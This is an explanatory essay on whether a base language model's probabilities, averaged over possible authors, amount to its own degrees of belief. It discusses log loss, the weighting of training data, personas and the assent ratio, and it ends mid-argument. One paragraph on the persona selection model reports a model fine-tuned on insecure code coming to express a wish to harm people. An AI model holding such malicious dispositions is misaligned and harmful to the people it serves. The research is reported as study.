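# The author-averaged text predictions of a pretrained language model as its own credence

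## How a pretrained model comes to average over authors

A pretrained language model is a neural network that, given a passage, assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It learns these probabilities from an enormous collection of documents whose writers disagree, make mistakes, tell jokes and invent stories, so its probability for any continuation averages over the kinds of author who might be writing. On one view, this average is the model's own degree of belief. The main objection is that the average measures how likely a sentence is to appear in writing, and a false sentence can be very likely to appear. On a more radical view, such a model has no beliefs about the world at all.

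### Tokens, base models and credence

Language models work with tokens, each a word or part of a word, which *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) calls "the atomic units of text". A model has a fixed vocabulary of them. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary the network computes a score $z_i$ from the passage so far, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

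$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The next-token distribution consists of a probability for each possible next token, all positive and summing to 1. After "The Earth revolves around the", an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model puts a high probability on "sun" and much less on unrelated words. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, each given the ones before it, gives the probability of a whole sentence or book.

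A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Companies make chatbots by training base models further, which changes the probabilities they assign to text. The original training minimizes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. The loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a token given probability 0.01. Over many documents, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows similar passages, and this is a large part of the case for reading the probabilities as degrees of belief.

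In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 thinks rain fairly likely and should welcome an even-odds bet on it. Credences are also subject to rules of coherence. For instance, a person's credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether such norms apply to language models at all. A model's next-token probabilities attach to strings rather than claims, so anyone who wants to read a credence off a model must first pick a string to stand for the claim, such as "Yes" after a question.

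### The encyclopedia experiment

The idea that a language model contains many authors predates any experiment on it. The 2020 forum post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* compared GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, to a library, where two books can contradict each other without causing a problem. The post suggested that if school science and flat-earth rants have different styles, the model's apparent opinion about the shape of the Earth will depend on which style it is continuing.

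*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) studies this with an imagined encyclopedia written by a committee. A third of the authors believe a set A of propositions such as "cats are mammals", a third believe a different set B, and the remaining third, called O-type authors, believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labeling who wrote them, and trained a small LSTM on them. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind current language models.

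Andreas then had the network generate articles. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the one-third share each type had in the training data. The articles contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's did, but each article kept to the habits of one type of author. Andreas also trained a simple linear classifier to identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article, and it was 98% accurate on articles outside its training data.

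The network's figure of 98% is the highest possible if A and B are the same size and do not overlap (Andreas requires only that they differ) and if each token is one proposition. On these assumptions, an O-type author's first five propositions all come from the same set one time in sixteen, and nothing in the text then shows the author's type. Even a perfect reasoner would misjudge those articles, which make up about 2% of the total.

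The information about authorship also controls what the network writes. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, 89% of the samples were A-type, and the rest were O-type.

The toy example is much simplified, with authors who come in equal numbers and never joke or lie. Andreas grants that real writers do not list facts at random, and he sketches a fuller process in which a person with beliefs and desires is drawn from a population, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance from that intention. A training corpus contains only the utterances. On his account, a language model is a smoothed version of their overall distribution, with the people averaged out. He concludes that belief belongs to the simulated authors and not to the model as a whole. Real models also keep to one author less reliably than the toy model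 does. Andreas opens with a GPT-3 sample in which a narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them as a child.

### The author mixture

Written as a formula, the picture is short:

$$p(x) = \sum_a p(a)\, p(x \mid a)$$

Here $x$ is a string of text and $a$ ranges over kinds of author. The weight $p(a)$ is the probability that a piece of text comes from an author of kind $a$, and $p(x \mid a)$ is the probability that such an author writes $x$. A distribution with this form is an author mixture. The sum describes the distribution that training pushes the network towards, though nobody programs the sum into the network.

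Take the question whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It is not, but the claim that it is has been popular for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three kinds of author write about the matter. Careful writers produce 60% of the relevant text and answer yes 2% of the time. Careless repeaters of popular facts produce 25% and answer yes 90% of the time. Fiction and jokes supply the last 15%, and there the answer is yes half the time. The mixture gives

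$$0.60 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.50 = 0.312$$

or about 0.31. No group answers yes 31% of the time. Nor need any single writer be 31% confident: every one of them could be certain, some of yes and some of no, and the average would come out the same. Nearly three quarters of the 0.31 comes from the careless repeaters, who write a quarter of the text.

Statisticians had this formula long before there were language models. In Bayesian statistics one starts with an unknown quantity $\theta$, a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ over its possible values, and a rule $p(y \mid \theta)$ for how likely each observation $y$ would be if $\theta$ had a given value. Before any data come in, the probability of observing $y$ is an average over the prior. This is the prior predictive distribution, which aloctavodia (2024), in *Prior predictive distribution*, defines as

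$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Prediction* has an example very similar to the Great Wall one, about the share of a university's statistics students who treat "data" as a singular noun. The prior puts probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.49 on the shares 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The probability that a randomly picked student prefers the singular is the sum of each share times its probability. This is 0.742, which again is none of the five candidate values.

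If kinds of author replace $\theta$ and text replaces $y$, the integral becomes the sum above. The mathematical match is exact, but the uncertainty is about different things. There is one true share of students who prefer the singular, and the prior spreads probability over its possible values. Many kinds of author exist, both careful and careless, and the uncertainty is about which kind wrote the passage at hand.

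A prior predictive distribution is also only as sensible as its prior. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for the widely used statistics program Stan, shows this with a football league. The modeller chooses a prior on the teams' scoring rates that looks neutral, draws rates from it, and uses them to simulate matches. The averaging is done correctly, but the prior is so unrealistic that nineteen of twenty simulated results for one fixture have a margin of more than a hundred.

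The hidden variable does not have to be a kind of author. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, average over belief states:

$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w)}\left[\,p(z \mid w)\,\right]$$

where $z$ is a text, $w$ is a full description of the world as some speaker believes it to be, and $p(w)$ is the probability that a speaker contributing to the corpus has that belief state. Their example is the text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." One term in the average belongs to the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók, another to a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker, and the text is much likelier given Ragnar. Merrill and colleagues are careful to use one symbol for $p(z)$, the frequency with which a text should turn up in the corpus, and another for the probability that the text is true.

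Their version makes the Great Wall figure easy to interpret, but only if the speakers are honest. A speaker who writes only what he or she believes will answer yes with probability 1 or 0, depending on the belief, so the average is the share of relevant text that comes from believers. A comedian who answers yes as a joke also counts towards the average, even though that answer reports nobody's belief.

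### What sets the weights

A pretrained model weights each kind of author by its share of the training text. The number and reliability of such authors do not matter in themselves. Someone who posts ten thousand careless comments outweighs an astronomer with one good page. Accurate authors gain weight only if they write more, or if the model's developers seek out their text.

Two efforts to classify web text give some idea of the real proportions. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort web pages into 24 formats, including knowledge articles, comment sections, creative writing, personal blogs and spam, and applied them to a corpus of 200 billion tokens. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that its own filtered web corpus is 15.94% tutorials, 15.12% nonfiction writing, 14.56% knowledge articles and 11.54% personal blogs,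 with a moderate share of creative writing. Such tables are about the closest anyone has come to measuring $p(a)$, but they are still not very close, because a tutorial can be wrong throughout and a format is at best a rough clue to how careful the writer was.

*Olmo 3* (2025) fully documents what went into a model's training data. The main training mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%, or roughly one token in 2,400, so Wikipedia, where most people would check a claim about the Great Wall, has almost no weight except through the many web pages that draw on it.

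The developers also cut the web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies of documents, then near copies, then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. These steps remove most copies of an article about the Great Wall that appears on a thousand sites. They don't remove a false claim that a thousand people have each made in a sentence of their own, because one sentence is far too short to count as a repeated passage.

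Next they changed the balance of topics. They trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a set of benchmark tests. The mixture they chose had a much larger share of science, mathematics, technology and software than the web does. The choice of test greatly affects whose writing the model learns from. Wettig and colleagues found that the best mixture for MMLU, a test of broad academic knowledge, favours science pages, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while the best one for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, favours home and hobby pages and tutorials.

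Finally, the Olmo developers repeated text that a classifier rated highly. One of their curves discards the lowest-rated 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times. The classifier learned its ratings from examples of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so they don't measure truth. But if it did pick out exactly the careful writers, and their text appeared seven times and everyone else's once, the Great Wall figure would fall from 0.31 to 0.08 without any writer changing their mind.

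Some of the authors are not people. Before calling the base model finished, the developers trained it on a further 100 billion tokens, and they label more than half of these as synthetic in their own table. One portion consists of Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote as multiple-choice questions. A base model trained on such data still does nothing except predict text.

### What a context does to the average

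So far the weights have stayed put. Once a model has a context $c$, some text to continue, they move:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(x \mid a, c), \qquad p(a \mid c) = \frac{p(a)\, p(c \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(c \mid a')}$$

The second equation is Bayes' rule. Authors who would have been likely to write the context gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose the question about the Great Wall comes at the end of a breathless paragraph of amazing facts, and that the likelihood of this style is 0.1 for careful writers, 0.6 for careless repeaters and 0.3 for fiction and jokes. Suppose also that the style is evidence only of which group the writer belongs to, so each group still answers yes at the same rate as before.

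| Kind of author | Share of text | Rate of "yes" | Likelihood of the style | Share given the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful writers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.235 |
| Careless repeaters | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.588 |
| Fiction and jokes | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.176 |

With the new shares, the average rises to about 0.62. If only the opening before the question changes, to dry, encyclopedic prose with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the average drops to about 0.10.

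A pretrained model's average over possible authors narrows as it reads more text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences that each came from a new artificial language, never labelled and never reused. To predict a sequence well, the model had to work out its language from the tokens so far. An ideal predictor averages over all possible languages, weighting each by how well it explains those tokens, and nearly all the weight shifts to the right language as the sequence grows.

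In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) tested whether trained networks really behave like this or would only do so if training were perfect. They used a setting where they could calculate the correct answer, training a transformer on sequences of ones and zeros. Each sequence was generated like flips of a biased coin, with every degree of bias equally likely. They then had the network continue sequences many times and took the proportion of ones in each completed sequence as one sample of the bias it was implicitly using. When the network started from nothing, the samples were spread almost evenly, as the training prior was. When it started from 32 symbols, five of them ones, the samples closely matched the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes.

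Two of their other points show why it is hard to infer the mixture from a real model's predictions. First, very different distributions over the hidden variable can lead to the same prediction, so one cannot tell from a figure of 0.31 whether it comes from three sharply opposed groups or from one kind of author who says yes 31% of the time. Second, the weights a network gives to different kinds of author can differ from their shares of its training data. Earlier researchers trained transformers on a limited collection of tasks and found that, once the collection was large enough, the networks behaved as if tasks came from the whole range of possible ones, even though remembering the actual collection would have predicted the training data better. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same thing with their method. If careful writers produced 60% of a corpus, that is therefore good evidence about the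 weight a model gives them, but the model's weight may not be 60%.

A further difficulty with natural language is that nobody knows the true list of hidden variables. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models each document by drawing a latent context and then tokens that depend on it, and explicitly presents this as a modelling choice. Using "kind of author" as the hidden variable is also a choice, and a good one for questions about belief, since authors are the ones who have beliefs.

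People often call the author-averaged figure "unconditioned", meaning that no line above the question identifies the writer as, say, an astronomer or a novelist. But the model still has context, because any question put to it is context. The 60, 25 and 15% in the Great Wall example were shares of the relevant text, so they already depended on the topic. The wording of the question shifts them again. "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" is a natural heading for a page that debunks the claim, and "Did you know that the Great Wall..." is a natural opening for a page that repeats it. With no context at all, the model would have only a distribution over how documents begin, and hardly any documents have anything to do with the Great Wall. Each way of asking the question therefore gives its own average, so there is no single unconditioned probability of yes.

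### Personas and later training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the blog of Anthropic's alignment researchers, is the most developed recent statement of the picture and extends it to chatbots. It describes base models as able to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people, and AI systems in and out of stories. Marks, Lindsey and Olah credit the idea to Andreas and others. Their personas include more than authors. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, a model has to track what each colleague wants and believes, as well as the story's implied author.

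According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model "a distribution over personas", and the training that turns it into a chatbot updates this distribution. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, the character whose lines the model is predicting, and shifts weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people. On their account, the bad code was evidence about the character writing it, so malicious, subversive and sarcastic characters gained weight. The effect went away when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, as their account predicts if complying with such a request isn't evidence of malice.

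Context can also partly narrow a model's predictions towards one character, without further training. Marks and colleagues mention an earlier team that got a rudimentary assistant from a model that only predicts text by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas account for everything an assistant does. But if their account is even roughly right, a chatbot's answer about the Great Wall comes from a distribution that developers have deliberately narrowed towards one helpful and well-informed character. Developers have not narrowed a base model's distribution in this way, so comedians and writers who carelessly repeat claims keep whatever weight the training text and the context give them.

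## The case that the average is the model's credence

Researchers often treat a model's output probabilities as its degrees of belief without arguing that they are. Keeling and Street (2024) collect examples in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. One team describes the probability of a model's top answers, compared with the others, as "a kind of confidence measure". Another likens two models to two students who give the same exam answer but are not equally sure of it. Keeling and Street think most researchers mean such statements literally, as claims that the model has a state of the same kind as human confidence.

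The practice continues in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which has a model play a guessing game about animals. For each candidate animal, the experimenters ask the model whether the animal fits all the questions and answers so far. They rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to 1 and use the rescaled probability of "Yes" as the animal's score. They discard animals that score below 0.2.

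Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, oppose this practice and distinguish two positions behind it. One is that a model of text already supplies usable probabilities for events in the world, perhaps after a simple transformation. The other is that the probabilities are usable even when someone has instructed the model to predict an answer. Wagner and Abend find both views "common even in respected venues". The claim about author averages extends the first position by treating the probabilities as the model's own beliefs as well as useful estimates. The case for it has to be assembled from the arguments of people who each hold only part of it, some of whom reject the conclusion.

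### Log loss as a test of honesty

Suppose a weather forecaster privately has a credence of 0.7 in rain, and her employer fines her according to her forecast $q$ and what then happens. If the fine is the gap between $q$ and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, she expects to pay $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q$, or $0.7 - 0.4q$. Her best policy is to announce that rain is certain, which she does not believe. If the fine is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, she expects to pay

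$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.7$. Announcing 0.7 costs her 0.61 on average and announcing 0.9 costs her 0.76. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest report is always the single best one. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which squares the gap.

Log loss is the logarithmic rule applied to text. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a text $x$ gets written, which is the author mixture, and let $q(x)$ be the model's probability for it. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the expected loss in two:

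$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the writing is in itself, and no choice of $q$ affects it. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. Since $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$,

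$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \le 0$$

so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The best possible prediction is therefore the true distribution of text, with every kind of author in it at full weight.

In the Great Wall example, where 31.2% of answers are yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.312 has an expected loss of 0.62 on the answer. A model that matched the careful writers and gave "yes" a probability of 0.02 would have an expected loss of 1.23, about twice as much. Training reduces this loss, so it moves the model's prediction toward the average of all authors rather than the opinion of the best-informed ones.

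One reason developers use the logarithmic score rather than another proper rule is that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually occurred. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, apart from trivial rescalings. Computing the Brier score of a sentence would require the model's probability for every other possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, which is why *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls such a calculation intractable. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log loss of a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

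The result holds exactly for the target of training but only approximately for the network. Developers minimize the loss on a finite corpus, and a model that matched its corpus perfectly would give probability zero to every sentence not in it. Aboulalaâ explains that networks avoid this because similar contexts get similar internal representations, so what a network learns from one context carries over to others. He adds that a given network generally cannot produce the true distribution. At best, training finds the closest distribution that the network can produce.

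That a scoring rule is proper does not show that the number it scores expresses an opinion. The forecaster has an opinion before anyone scores her, and the rule gives her a reason to reveal it. Her expected fine is calculated from her own credences, so reporting them honestly minimizes it even if her opinions about rain are hopeless. In pretraining, the expected loss is calculated from the actual frequencies of text, and minimizing it creates the model's probabilities rather than revealing ones it already had. A defender of the credence view can still reply that nothing in pretraining rewards a gap between what the network has learned and what it outputs. Any regularity that would improve the predictions lowers the loss if the network uses it. Log loss alone gives no reason to make the model sound more or less sure than the evidence warrants, though a chatbot company may have such reasons.

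The rule scores the event that a particular token comes next in a particular document, such as "Yes", and not the event that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. As Aboulalaâ puts it, no term in the training objective "refers to the world". Hofweber and colleagues discuss accuracy using a different kind of Brier score, which compares each credence with 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The claim about the Great Wall is false, so on their measure a credence of 0.312 has a penalty of 0.097 and a credence of 0.02 has a penalty of only 0.0004, while the rule that scores tokens ranks the two numbers in the opposite order.

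The scoring argument gives good reason to think that the average is the right degree of belief to have about what a document says next. Keeling and Street would mostly accept this. They remark that a model's "confidence" could be shorthand for its token probabilities if researchers only attributed confidence about which token comes next. But researchers also attribute confidence about films, chemistry and medicine, which requires a further step from text to the world.

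### Whose number it is

Andreas attributed beliefs to the authors a model simulates but none to the model itself. The credence view also treats the model as simulating authors, but it attributes a belief to the model as well. The careful writer's near-certainty that the Wall is invisible and the comedian's jokes belong to those characters, but the figure of 0.31 comes from the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which are the same whichever character is speaking. Anyone with the model's whole distribution over texts, from which the average comes, can also get a particular character's probabilities by adding a context that identifies the character, but nobody can recover the whole distribution from one character. If any opinion is the model's own, and not one it produces on behalf of somebody else, the average is the natural candidate.

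In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) takes up the closely related question of what a user is addressing in a conversation with a chatbot. His answer, framed in terms of quasi-beliefs, does not help this argument. A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it will rain, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them too.

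*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates Chalmers considers for what has the quasi-beliefs. One is the model, an abstract function fixed by the network's design and parameters. Another is a physical instance, a piece of hardware running that function. A third is a virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers settles on a thread, a chain of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread continues even if a company moves the conversation to another data centre or switches it to another model halfway through.

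Chalmers rejects the model for three reasons. It is abstract and might never run. It does not change, whereas the thing a user talks to seems to learn during the conversation. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

A defender of the average can reply to each objection. The abstractness matters less if one means a particular trained network that is running. A prior probability doesn't change either, and the changes a user sees come from conditioning the same distribution on more text. The behaviour varies because one distribution over authors should give different answers after a flat-earth pamphlet and after an astronomy textbook. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because a person's credences normally shift in response to information about the matter in question. The passage of breathless amazing facts that moved the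 Great Wall figure from 0.31 to 0.62 gave evidence about who was writing, but none about the Wall.

The average also describes the model's state only until it samples the first token of an answer. If that token is "Yes", then by Bayes' rule the share of careful writers falls from 60% to about 4%, and the share of careless repeaters rises from 25% to 72%. If the same writer then had to answer the question afresh, the probability of yes would be about 0.77, up from 0.31, assuming the first answer is evidence only of the kind of writer. Chalmers thinks whatever we talk to should persist through a conversation and have reasonably coherent beliefs and desires, and the thread meets those standards better than the average does.

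Other researchers also tend to look for the mind, or the mind-like thing, inside a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread because a transformer carries so much forward from earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions. They also take seriously two views that associate the mind with a persona, one tying the persona to the model and the other to the instance. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models reason for a while, then measured the beliefs of separate copies that continued from the same point. The beliefs had changed enough during the reasoning that Smolin and Wilder think it can be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the base model's.

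Congdon disputes that the thread is a better candidate for having beliefs, objecting that a single instruction to play a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs, and prefers to say that the model predicts and steers. This slightly strengthens the case for the average, because the underlying predictor stays the same. But it supports calling the average the model's prediction rather than its belief, a word Congdon wants to avoid. The average is the model's own in the sense that the model's parameters determine it, much as a country's average income is a fact about the country even if nobody earns that amount.

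### A number for any claim

Even a reader who accepts all this needs some way to get from probabilities of strings to a credence in a claim. Hofweber and colleagues have the most careful proposal, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It takes any claim $c$, puts it as a question, and looks at how the model would continue. Their first attempt uses one word:

$$\mathrm{cr}(c) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{“Is it the case that } c\text{?”})$$

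This is too low, because people also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". The second attempt adds up the probabilities of all such replies. Let $A$ be the set of affirmative answers and $D$ the set of negative ones, and write $a(c)$ and $d(c)$ for their total probabilities after the question:

$$a(c) = \sum_{s \in A} P(s \mid \text{“Is it the case that } c\text{?”}), \qquad d(c) = \sum_{s \in D} P(s \mid \text{“Is it the case that } c\text{?”})$$

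But $a(c)$ is still too low to serve as a credence, since some of the probability goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree, such as a refusal to discuss the matter. A low $a(c)$ might mean only that the model is likely to change the subject. The last step is to leave those replies out and divide:

$$\mathrm{cr}(c) = \frac{a(c)}{a(c) + d(c)}$$

This is the assent ratio. Suppose a base model gives these probabilities, which are again invented, after being asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

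| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.12 |
| "Yeah" | 0.02 |
| "Of course." | 0.04 |
| "No" | 0.30 |
| "Not at all" | 0.04 |
| "Of course not." | 0.06 |
| Hedged answers, such as "Probably" | 0.10 |
| Anything else, such as another question | 0.32 |

The first formula gives 0.12. The affirmative answers add up to 0.18, and dividing that by 0.18 plus 0.40 gives 0.31, the same figure as in the earlier example, which counted only people who answered. Hofweber and colleagues also allow the Yes-No approximation, which uses only those two words. Here it gives 0.12 divided by 0.42, or 0.29.

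The sum's list must put each possible reply in exactly one place. A list that contains both "Yes" and "Yes, it is" counts the same texts twice, because "Yes, it is" begins with "Yes", and enough double counting could push $a(c)$ above 1. The full stop after "Of course" in the table is also needed, because "Of course not." begins with the same two words.

The ratio is attractive because it is general. It can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities alone, for any claim that someone can put as a question, including claims no one has ever written down. The definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues leave this requirement out on purpose. On their account, a model that violates it still has credences, but they are incoherent.

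Computing the credence also requires choosing a temperature, a setting users can change when they generate text. The scores $z_i$ are divided by the temperature before the softmax turns them into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.312 for "yes" and 0.688 for "no" become 0.17 and 0.83. Keeling and Street worry about a credence that depends on a setting users control, but they suggest the temperature used in training, usually 1, as the one non-arbitrary choice. The scoring argument supports them, because log loss made the probabilities match the text only at that temperature.

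Hofweber and colleagues do not hold the view that this section describes. They deny that a purely pretrained model has beliefs, because its training gives its internal states the function of matching text rather than of being true. They offer the ratio as a measure of how strongly a model believes something if it has beliefs, and they expect that some models with further training do. Someone who applies the formula to a base model's author average therefore needs a separate argument that the model has beliefs.

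### Tokens and propositions

Keeling and Street doubt that any formula of this kind can work. Credences attach to propositions, such as the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but output probabilities attach to tokens. To infer credences from output probabilities, a researcher needs what they call a bridge principle. They consider three candidates that follow the same steps as the assent ratio.

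The simple principle, which uses "Yes" alone, and the additive principle, which sums over its equivalents, fail for much the same reasons as Hofweber and colleagues' first two attempts. The normalised principle is the same as the assent ratio. Keeling and Street reject it because of answers such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". If "Yes" counts because it expresses an attitude to the claim, "probably" should count too. But it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", because the likelihood of a word and the confidence it expresses are on different scales.

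The first problem is that people can say a plain yes in many ways, and these strings divide the probability between them. Wagner and Abend use the established name for this, surface-form competition. The full assent ratio solves the problem in principle because it adds the strings back together. The two-word shortcut does not, and its errors for an author average need not be small or random, because the way people say yes may depend on who they are. Suppose, in the earlier example with three kinds of author, that careless repeaters write a plain "Yes" or "No" only a third of the time and otherwise prefer "Absolutely!" or "Nope", while everybody else uses the plain words. The full ratio is still 0.31, but the Yes-No approximation drops to 0.19 because it omits two thirds of the answers from the people most likely to say yes.

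Hedged answers are harder to deal with. Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure" because they want to ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, and that question becomes circular if the expressions help to define the credence. This is a reasonable motive, but it doesn't show that the resulting number is right. How much the exclusion matters depends on the case. In the table above, hedged answers have a probability of 0.10. The Great Wall figure would be 0.26 if all of them counted as no, and 0.41 if all of them counted as yes. With Keeling and Street's own numbers, and the remaining 18% on "No", the choice hardly matters, because the ratio is 0.80 and the possible range is 0.70 to 0.82.

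Leaving hedged answers out of the assent ratio matters a great deal for questions on which sensible people hedge. Suppose that, when asked whether there will be a recession next year, a model gives probability 0.04 to plain affirmations, 0.01 to plain denials and 0.60 to answers such as "possibly" and "hard to say". The assent ratio is 0.80, a fairly confident yes, but it is based on only the one in thirteen answers that are unhedged, and the writers of those answers are presumably not the most careful ones. Depending on how the hedged answers are counted, the figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.98. Degrees of belief are most useful for questions like this, where the ratio leaves out most of the answers.

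Treating the model's predictions as an average over authors suggests a way to combine the two scales. If the probability of "probably" is the share of authors who would write it, and an author who writes it is about 75% confident, then we can average the confidence that the authors express. For the *Fight Club* numbers this gives $0.70 \times 1 + 0.12 \times 0.75 + 0.18 \times 0 = 0.79$. The 75% has to come from outside the model, but a survey could supply it. The result is the average confidence that many writers say they have, and calling it the model's own belief takes a further argument.

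Wagner and Abend would drop token probabilities and have the model write out a probability in words or figures. This avoids having to match strings such as "probably heads" to events. With a base model, though, the written probability is still a continuation that some author might have produced, and another author might have given a different one.

Keeling and Street also object that a model's probabilities change with the wording of the question, as the Great Wall probabilities did. The assent ratio uses one wording, so strictly it assigns numbers to questions rather than claims.

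A disagreement about what a credence is underlies these technical points. Keeling and Street interpret researchers as talking about mental states that help cause behaviour, as a person's confidence that it will rain helps cause her to take an umbrella. They think language models plausibly have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current methods might fail to detect the states even if they exist. If credences are mental states of this kind, the assent ratio could at best be evidence of one. Many economists instead use the word for a number that summarizes an agent's choices and need not correspond to anything inside the agent, and the assent ratio is closer to this kind of credence. Hofweber and colleagues say that the ratio captures only "revealed belief", which is belief as shown in answers to questions, and that it would not work for a model able to lie.

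A number that summarizes behaviour is useful if it predicts behaviour other than the answer it came from. To test this, Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 different responses to each of 500 cases in each of three settings, such as deciding whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some responses were probability estimates, and others were decisions or bets. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, but it did much less well for weaker models. They criticize earlier work for treating the answer to a single prompt as the belief itself, a criticism that also applies to the assent ratio. Their test relies on models that can follow instructions to decide or bet, which a base model has not been trained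 to do. A base model can continue a story in which someone places a bet, but the bet then depends on which character it is writing.

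## The objection that it measures what gets written, not what is true

When asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a base model gives the probability of an answer. The main objection to the credence view is that this differs from the probability that the Wall is visible. Shanahan (2022) gave an early version in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", but in Shanahan's view the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. The model likewise continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a line about where Frodo Baggins returned to with "the Shire". It produces all three completions in the same way, although the first states a fact about the real world, the second hardly states a fact at all, and the third states a fact about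 an invented world.

Shanahan accepts that a model may know which words usually follow which. But knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is, and he calls confusing the two a "profound category mistake".

One quantity can measure another of a different kind. For example, anyone with the right scale can read a temperature from the height of a column of mercury. Text probabilities are harder to read this way because the right scale changes from claim to claim.

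### Truth and reporting

Let $t$ be a predictor's probability that a claim is true. Let $r$ be the rate at which people affirm the claim if it is true, and $f$ the rate at which they affirm it if it is false, counting only people who answer yes or no. An affirmative answer can come about in two ways, so its text probability is

$$m = t\,r + (1-t)\,f$$

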